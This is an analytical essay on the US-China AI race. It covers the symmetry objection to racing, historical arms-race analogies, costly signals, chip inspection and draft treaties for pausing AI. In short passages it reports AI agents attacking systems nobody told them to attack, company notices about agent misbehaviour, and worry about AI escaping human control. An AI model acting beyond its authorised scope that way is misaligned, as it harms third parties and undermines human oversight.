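Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, fearing that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first, he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In its most expensive year, the programme cost 0.4% of US economic output.

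Germany decided against a programme of that kind in June 1942. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction six months after Germany's decision. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he became the only scientist to resign from the American project.

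In the late 1950s Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation on how to prevent a surprise Soviet attack. In 1957 the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, and a US government panel had warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks. He doubted he would live to collect a pension, so he didn't join RAND's generous plan.

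By Ellsberg's account, the Soviet Union turned out in 1961 to have four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. An official estimate that September allowed for between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, still far below the prediction. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had helped create the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

The count also changed Ellsberg's mind about Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles than it did during the only years when they might have given it a decisive advantage, so Ellsberg concluded that it had probably not been planning to conquer the world. China's decision not to pool its computing power supports a similar inference, though a weaker one, because China may lack the chips to overtake the United States.

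Several people who commented on Belfield's essay thought it was too easy to criticise these decisions in hindsight. If Germany had been building a bomb, waiting for proof could have been catastrophic. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start. The clearer mistake was continuing after better information arrived, as the United States did in both cases. Belfield also concedes that governments sometimes underestimate a rival, as the Americans did when they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take a decade. The two cases show that such mistakes happen, but they don't establish how often.

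A rival can also doubt restraint that is real. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet government assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Chinese government could make the same mistake about an American pause.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before, and recommends watching data centres' electricity use and the number of chips smuggled in. Belfield suggests checking whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. These signs could reveal a large project but would be less useful for showing whether its leaders were trying to win or only to keep up.

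### What the answer does to the objection

If China is not racing and would not start, the American argument for racing rests on a false premise and fails even without the symmetry objection. A defender of racing can answer that Chinese companies are only months behind and would probably reach superintelligence eventually, whatever Beijing plans. That may be true, but without a race there would be more time for safety research and negotiation, and it would be harder to justify accepting a large risk now.

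The symmetry objection is strongest if China would race only in response to the United States, because American racing would then create the danger it was meant to prevent. There are some signs of this. Chip controls have given China a reason to build its own chip industry, and Hu Xijin uses American talk of victory to argue that China must stay on its guard. When the Trump administration published a plan in 2025 that began by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said it had become very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues think Americans imagined the race, but fear that China may yet feel compelled to join it.

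The objection is weaker if China would race whatever the United States did. An American pause would not stop Alibaba from following its roadmap, and Zhipu has commercial reasons to want a model that trains itself. The Fudan researchers write that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. If China would race anyway, the US government could fairly say it had not caused the Chinese effort, though it would still have to show racing was less dangerous than the alternatives.

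The evidence up to December 2026 best fits a Chinese government determined not to depend on the United States or fall far behind it, and a few Chinese companies that want much more. Such a government would probably respond to an American sprint. Its response to an American slowdown is harder to predict because the United States has not yet tried one.

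## Which differences between the two sides would break the symmetry?

Defenders of racing usually answer the symmetry objection by naming a difference between the two countries, such as free elections or a technical lead, that lets only one of them make the argument. But even if a difference gives only one country a good reason to race, the other may race anyway.

Three questions help in judging each proposed difference. Could the rival make the same claim as plausibly? Could someone from a third country check the claim? Would the difference change the rival's behaviour, or only show who is in the right?

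| Difference | Could the rival claim it as plausibly? | Can a third party check it? | Does it change what the rival does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better political system | It can claim it, perhaps with worse evidence | Present institutions, yes; their use of superintelligence, no | Not if the rival rejects the judgement |
| A technical lead | Not on the same measure | Partly, since companies can hide their best models | Yes, but fear may speed the rival up |
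| Greater care over safety | Each side can believe it of itself | Partly | Mainly if the methods spread |
| Openness to outside scrutiny | Only by letting outsiders in | Yes | It can reduce the rival's doubts |
| Not having started the race | Yes, by picking a different first move | The dates, but not which move counts | Hardly at all |
| Readiness to stop if the other stops | Easily in words, less easily in conduct | Partly | Yes, if the rival believes it and prefers restraint |

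### A better political system

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that "AI built in democracies will lead to better technology for all of humanity". This ranking is neutral in that it judges the outcomes by their benefit to everyone. Chinese writers rank them the other way, but the evidence for the two rankings may not be equally strong.

If a perfectly fair panel compared the two systems and judged the American one better, the Chinese version of the racing argument would have a false premise, and the symmetry of reasons would be broken. (A finding for China would break it in Beijing's favor.) But Washington would still have to defend the other premises of its argument.

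The finding would also matter less the harder AI is to control. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes when writing about China that the same systems will obey governments. If the winner, whichever side it was, had a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, the difference between the two governments would matter in only 80% of cases, falling to 40% if the chance were 60%.

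Chinese officials who rejected the panel's finding would keep racing for the same reasons as before, and the finding might make them more likely to race. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% danger, a government should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will hold back too. Suppose Chinese officials put that chance at 60%, then lower it to 20% when Washington announces that it is the better side and may therefore race. They should now race too, even if everything Washington said about the two systems was true.

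A political system could also affect the rival by making a government's promises easier to believe. Free newspapers and an independent legislature make a secret project harder to hide. But elections let a new president drop a predecessor's promises.

### A lead and the freedom to slow down

A technical lead weakens the leader's excuse for haste, because a leader can slow down and still finish first. But it isn't evidence of which side would be the better winner.

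In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination, and he saw "no options" in that dilemma. His 2026 position that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead follows the same reasoning.

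Suppose China would need eight months at its present speed to reach the current American level. The United States could stop for eight months, work at half speed for sixteen, or work at three-quarters speed for thirty-two. In each case it would give up eight months of progress, and China would catch up at the end. If it wanted to keep a four-month lead, it could give up only four months of progress.

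An eight-month lead may be too short, and the more dangerous AI is, the less a lead can do by itself. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. With an eight-month lead, the other four to sixteen months would have to come from slowing China down or from an agreement with it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and concludes that an agreement is probably necessary.

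Modest measures fit within a lead of this size. Amodei proposes a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, in which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has promised to try would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. These are middle values from a model with very uncertain results, but even a delay several times as long might fit within the lead.

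Amodei's limit may also be too strict. It treats China's speed as fixed, though some Chinese companies learn from American models and might slow down without new ones to copy. It also measures the lead only by model quality. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once their models were equally good. In that case, an American company that had used up its lead could work at little more than half speed and still keep up.

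Haste also causes delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to. But Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or copy them overnight. A company with weak security may have no lead to give up, and it would need some of the time gained by slowing down to protect its work.

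If both governments followed Amodei's rule, each would have to move at least as fast as the other when they were level. Any shared speed would satisfy the rule, including zero, so it doesn't require a fast race. But only a side that was ahead could slow down first without breaking it.

The side that is ahead has reasons to postpone using its freedom to slow down. Anthropic, which wants democracies to extend their lead, says that the competition has no finish line. In a contest without an end, the leader can always put off slowing down. Those who want to get ahead in order to slow down should therefore say how large a lead would be enough and how much of it they would give up. Otherwise other countries can't distinguish them from people who simply want to win.

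### How a lead looks from behind

An observer first has to know which area a lead is in. Bauschard imagines the United States having the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Each could truthfully say it was ahead. A lead matters to the racing argument only if it changes what one side could do to the other, for example by letting it disable weapons the other could not defend.

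Secrecy is a further problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. A high risk rules out racing forever, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. An American company that paused its public releases might not reassure Beijing if officials there suspected it had a better system that it hadn't released.

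*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a forum post, asks American readers to imagine being in China's position. In its story, China's public models are six months ahead, there are rumours of far better ones, and Beijing refuses to talk. Congress eventually demands that China stop and threatens a nuclear strike. The post claims that China would almost certainly react in a similar way to an American lead. That is much too confident, since a nuclear attack on the United States would invite the destruction of China. But an American who would be frightened in the story has reason to expect that an American lead would frighten Beijing. Bauschard cites a less extreme warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought AGI was near.

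Over time, a larger American lead could also make American AI safer but Chinese AI more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so a country that has fallen behind could try to catch up by neglecting safety.

### What safety costs the leader

Companies often say that safety laws would give China the lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander tried to quantify this effect by estimating the cost of the American laws then under discussion. These laws mostly required large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

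Alexander assumed that the tests would cost a company about $25 million and that training a next-generation model would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies suggested that staff time and delay would raise the true cost about tenfold, to 1%. Later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%. An American model that could have been ten times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large.

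Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, a 2% increase in costs shortens it by only three to six days. Alexander concedes that a rule might add 10% to costs rather than 1%, and that there might be ten such rules. Together they would multiply costs by about 2.6 and shorten the lead by five to ten months, which could decide a close race.

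Chip exports make a much larger difference in the figures Alexander cites. The United States was due to add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much under one proposal for legal sales. Alexander notes that some opponents of safety rules who warn about China also favour selling it chips. They are therefore not consistently trying to protect the American lead.

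The estimate is good evidence that testing and disclosure would not be too great a burden. It doesn't show the same for a long pause, since a six-month pause means losing six months of progress. But some safety measures might help the leader. Astral Codex Ten mentions rules on protecting models from theft, which would also keep out Chinese spies, and suggests that visible American caution might strengthen the people in China who want more attention to safety. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now also says the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions.

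### What the winner does next

A lead is worth protecting at great risk only if the leader can do something with it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do in the year or two between its own AGI and China's. It could try to cripple Chinese projects by hacking them, or ask the United Nations to ban them and approve air strikes. It could also share the technology with Beijing, or have a year of very fast economic growth and wait for China to catch up. Gwern rejects the answer that the AI will think of something, because the plans it could carry out might be ones people had already refused to use.

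Hacking and air strikes would give China the grievance it lacked while both sides were only building. If the United States was willing to share the technology, it could have offered to do so before the race. If it did nothing, racing would have prevented only the harm China could have done with a head start, not the harm China might do later with superintelligence. That makes D, the harm of a Chinese victory, much smaller in the lesser-evil calculation.

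Anthropic argues more convincingly that a large lead would let the United States negotiate with China on favourable terms. China might well accept such terms if it had no hope of catching up, but if it expected to catch up within a year, it could wait. The argument therefore works best for a large, lasting lead. An American president who intended to bargain could tell Beijing now what the terms would be.

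Gwern also asks who the "you" in these plans is. The people who argue for a race may not be in office when somebody wins it, and a later government might prefer whatever is easiest.

### Care and openness

If one country were more likely to keep control of superintelligence, outsiders would have a reason to prefer its victory whatever they thought of its politics. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and that none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anyone can check these publication records, but a laboratory may run tests without publishing them.

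American companies also publish more about their failures. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its AI agents. Counting known incidents would therefore make the more candid side look worse, while counting published tests would make it look better.

One side can be more careful than its rival and still not be careful enough. Mowshowitz calls even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate". A country can also share its safety methods with a rival, which it can't do with its constitution. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. If Chinese companies did so, a Chinese victory would become less dangerous, and the United States would have less reason to race. So a government that says it must win because it is more careful should be giving those methods away.

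Openness to outside scrutiny makes the other claims easier to judge, and it is easy to check whether a company lets inspectors in. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Chinese companies can point out that anyone can download many of their models, which American companies rarely allow with their best ones. Outsiders can see what a published model does, but an evaluator inside the company can also see how the staff train it and whether they keep their promises. Scrutiny would reassure a rival only if the rival trusted the evaluators, and Beijing has little reason to trust American evaluators chosen by an American company. But a company would worry that evaluators its rival trusted might steal its secrets.

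### Who started it

*Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying that America "is the country that started the AI race". If he is right, the United States can't claim to be merely responding. But people who agree on the dates of each side's steps could still disagree about which step began the race. A Chinese official might choose the American chip controls of 2022, and an American might choose the Chinese industrial plans that came several years earlier.

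Even an agreed answer would be of limited use, because neither side can change its past to reassure the other. It might still show which government should do more to end the race.

### Readiness to stop

Unlike everything else in the table, readiness to stop if the other side stops works best when both sides have it. If both governments were ready to stop and each knew this about the other, the race would end without their having to agree on which was better or more careful.

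If the rival verifiably stopped, we would learn whether people mean the racing argument. Someone who says "we race only because they would win otherwise" would then have no reason to continue. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Only the first reason is about a rival. If China stopped, he could still favour continuing for the benefits, but he would have to justify the danger without appealing to China.

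Conduct can be much better evidence of this readiness than promises. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that the United States would stop if China did, and will hold back only if that chance is at least 44%. They think a willing American government would promise to stop with probability 0.9 and an unwilling one with probability 0.8, because promises are easy to make. After hearing the promise, they should raise their estimate only to 43%. Now suppose the United States halts its largest training runs for three months and lets outsiders check. If a willing government would do this with probability 0.6 and an unwilling one with probability 0.1, their estimate should rise to 80%. Lifland wants the United States to pause first partly to show China that it is serious.

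There are good objections to giving this difference so much weight. A pause doesn't burden every country equally. A leader that proposes to freeze development may be trying to keep its lead, as some Chinese critics suspect, so its readiness to pause is weaker evidence of good faith than the same readiness in a country that is behind. A leader would be more convincing if it paused while its rival caught up a little. Amodei's limit permits this, since a country with an eight-month lead can pause for three months and still be ahead.

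A government could also offer to stop because it expected a refusal, or stop in public and continue in secret. A rival that wants to dominate others would treat a pause as an opportunity. In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was fairly sceptical about cooperation with China, though he thought the United States should try. As he understood it, American delegations had found little interest there in discussing AI safety. He expected treaties to make things perhaps 10% safer unless compelling evidence emerged that AI threatened every country. By September 2026 incidents with AI agents had helped convince him that the industry should slow down. China's leaders may change their minds too, so a refusal one year is weak evidence of how they would answer the next.

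The most serious objection is that readiness to stop can't show which side ought to win if the talks fail. A brutal government might be willing to stop because it was losing, and a decent one might refuse because it had no way to check that its rival had complied. The two sides' political systems and safety practices would then matter again. But if a government had made an offer its rival could verify, and its rival refused, it could at least show that it had not raced on a guess about what the rival would do.

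## How could both sides stop without trusting each other?

If a government says it is racing only because its rival is, it can offer to stop if the rival stops. If each government believed the other's offer, neither would have that excuse to keep racing, and each would have a reason to stop, because stopping would make the other stop too.

President Kennedy made a conditional promise of this kind on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, so the promise was only one cause.

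If each government promises to stop once the other has stopped, both can wait forever without breaking their word. Treaties usually avoid this problem by taking effect for everyone at once. Without a treaty, one side can pause for a short period and extend the pause only if the other joins. If the United States paused for 30 days and needed another 30 to be sure that China had not paused, China would gain about two months, or a quarter of an eight-month American lead.

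A promise to stop also provides little assurance if one side could break it and gain a decisive advantage before the other responded. Suppose a country that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to gain that advantage, while its rival would need three months to notice and four to respond. The rival would respond within seven months, so cheating would fail. But if AI systems that do their own research cut the 12 months to five, cheating would succeed, though neither government had changed its aims. The margin between the time needed to cheat and the time needed to respond may be shrinking. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

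Governments could make cheating slower. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider shutting down existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. Anyone who cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They don't recommend this because they want people to be able to keep using today's AI, so the treaty they propose depends on catching cheating quickly.

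### Signals that cost something

A government determined to win might also offer to stop, hoping its rival would believe it. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argued that a state can prove its good faith by making a concession too large for a greedy state to be willing to make. The concession must also be small enough for a peaceful state to risk before it knows how the rival will respond.

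Suppose a government bent on winning would gain 6 points by tricking its rival into stopping and lose 3 for each month it paused. It would fake a pause of up to two months. A government that wants mutual restraint might lose only 1 point a month, since it thinks racing is dangerous anyway, and gain 6 if the rival joined. If it thought the rival 60% likely to join, it would risk a pause of about three and a half months. A three-month pause would therefore be convincing, unlike a one-month pause, which either government might make. But if the government that wants restraint thought the rival less than one-third likely to join, it would not risk even two months, so it could not prove its good faith by pausing. Sacrifices of this kind can build trust, but they may require a little to begin with.

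In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin with smaller risks. Under his plan, a state would announce a series of modest steps that its rival can check, and carry them out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. It would invite the rival to respond in kind, and keep enough weapons to defend itself throughout. If the rival took advantage, the state would resist that move and then return to the plan. A greedy state could easily fake one step, but faking a long series would require increasing sacrifices.

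Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, tried both signals of peaceful intent that a hostile government could easily send and signals that it would be reluctant to send. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and continued its own. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking NATO for anything in return. A hostile government would have been reluctant to do this because it would have needed those tanks to invade Western Europe.

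Kydd credits concessions like these with persuading Western leaders that the Soviet Union had changed. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. Gorbachev also needed to save money, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. They were still good evidence, because they made a surprise attack harder whatever his motive.

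Some proposed AI pauses are more like the test moratorium. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low, but even a company bent on winning could accept a delay several times as long. Stopping research as well would be far more convincing, because a company or government bent on winning would not want to give up that progress.

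China could also signal that it had stopped. It has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a pause in training might look like the result of a chip shortage. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres would be more persuasive, since a government with a secret programme would be reluctant to allow it.

### What inspectors could check

If each side can check what the other is doing, neither needs to trust the other as much. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% danger, a government had to think its rival at least 44% likely to hold back. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a secret project early enough for the other side to resume without having lost ground, the required likelihood would fall to about 29%. With a 90% chance, it would fall to about 7%.

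Most proposals for policing an AI agreement rely on counting and monitoring chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure nobody misuses the chips inspectors know about.

New chips are relatively easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for these chips. Both governments would have to accept inspectors in their own factories, including the ones China is building to escape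 American export controls.

Inspectors could also learn much about what a known data centre was doing by installing cameras, measuring its power use and network traffic, and rerunning part of a declared job to see whether they got the same result. If doubts remained, they could have the power switched off. Scher and colleagues admit that inspections might leak sensitive information. Engineers are working on checks that would reveal less, such as cryptographic proof that a company had trained its model as it declared.

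Existing chips that a country has hidden would be the hardest to police. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but it has identified the buildings that hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find the buildings. Researchers use the H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above this size but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

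How much a hidden data centre matters depends on the limit governments set on training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would ban only those above 10²⁷. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated maximum.

| Hidden H100s | Could satellites find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
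|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost certainly not | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner disguises the site | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Probably, though a disguised site might escape | 7 hours | 10 months |

Satellites alone could do a lot to enforce the higher limit, but to enforce the lower one, governments would have to find nearly every group of a few hundred chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

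They prefer the lower limit because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 10²⁷ today. For the same reason, they would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

A ban on research would be harder to check than a limit on chips, because a new algorithm takes up no space and uses no electricity. Scher and colleagues point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them, watch where they work and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that permitted training runs used no unfamiliar methods. But AI systems already do a growing share of the research, so a secret project may soon need far fewer people, which would leave fewer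 who could reveal it.

No inspection can rule out a secret project entirely, but repeated inspections can show that one is unlikely. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that China has a secret project, and that each year's inspections would have a 60% chance of finding it. If inspectors find nothing for two years, the officials should lower their estimate to about 6%. This assumes that the second year's inspections don't have the same blind spots as the first year's.

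Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge gaps in their analysis. The figure of 10,000 H100s rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also don't work out how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is what two governments that distrust each other would most want to know.

### Who should slow down first

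People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much to ask of China, and when. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading AI company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He added that the steps didn't have to happen strictly in this order.

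In his November essay, Amodei outlined an American law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. It would also regulate the overall pace of progress and limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. He wants the United States to work with China on safety but keep its controls on chip exports.

Almost nothing in this plan depends on Beijing. That makes the plan easier to start, but it can gain only as much time as the American lead allows. The export controls also make the third step harder, because Chinese critics already suspect that Americans want a slowdown to keep China behind.

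Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, replied on 1 December with the plan described earlier, in which the United States pauses first and resumes only if talks with China fail. If they do, Lifland would also try to slow China down. The disagreement is largely about whether safety work needs an extra year or two, as Amodei hopes, or many years. If Amodei is right, a careful leader could gain much of the extra time it needs without a treaty.

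They also differ about what to limit. Amodei would let the government block models that are too capable for their safety measures. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap seems better suited to an agreement between rivals, because foreign inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can agree on whether a model is safe.

The usual objection to pausing first is that China would use the time to catch up. Anthropic says the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid squandering their advantage. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But a pause with an end date would use up only part of that lead, and American officials would learn whether China was willing to stop.

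The objection is much weaker against a limit that binds both countries. One agreement Lifland would like to negotiate is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. It would limit training to 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. A Chinese company that obeyed the limit could not train another model on even R1's scale, so it could not catch up by training larger models. It might still steal an American model, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

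Under the draft treaty, a council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement and could admit other countries. Companies would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but could keep using existing models. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The United States now uses export controls to stay ahead of China. Under the treaty, both countries would use them mainly against states that refused to join, and members could get computing power for permitted uses.

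An agreement between the two countries alone would probably not last. Scher and colleagues think that, without worldwide enforcement, some other country would reach the same point within a couple of years. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and let members disrupt a dangerous project if those failed. A country outside the treaty could reasonably fear the power to disrupt projects, especially if the two strongest members decided when to use it.

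The racing argument could also return after both sides had signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of leaving the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A government that wanted to leave could exaggerate its suspicions. The treaty would be more stable if it required a government to present its evidence and request an inspection before withdrawing.

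Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore suggested reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and share information, and adding limits later.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the two governments have so far produced some of those early measures but no limits. They held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

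According to the official Chinese list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to continue their dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House used nearly the same wording, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

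A channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. AI agents have already attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an act of war, and a quick explanation from Washington could help. The explanation would be fairly believable, because a government gains little by admitting that one of its companies has lost control of its AI. But a week after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel in a speech on 10 November, officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

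In that speech, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This would make AI safer in both countries without requiring either to slow down. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

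Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

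The main result on AI was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises would be hard to check, because an officer who approved every AI recommendation within seconds would still count as involved.

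Neither promise restricts what the two countries may build, and Bessent said the new one had nothing to do with their competition. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

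Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could try out verification by exchanging lists of their largest data centres. Each government could check most of the other's list by satellite, and would learn something about the other's honesty before either had to limit its AI development.
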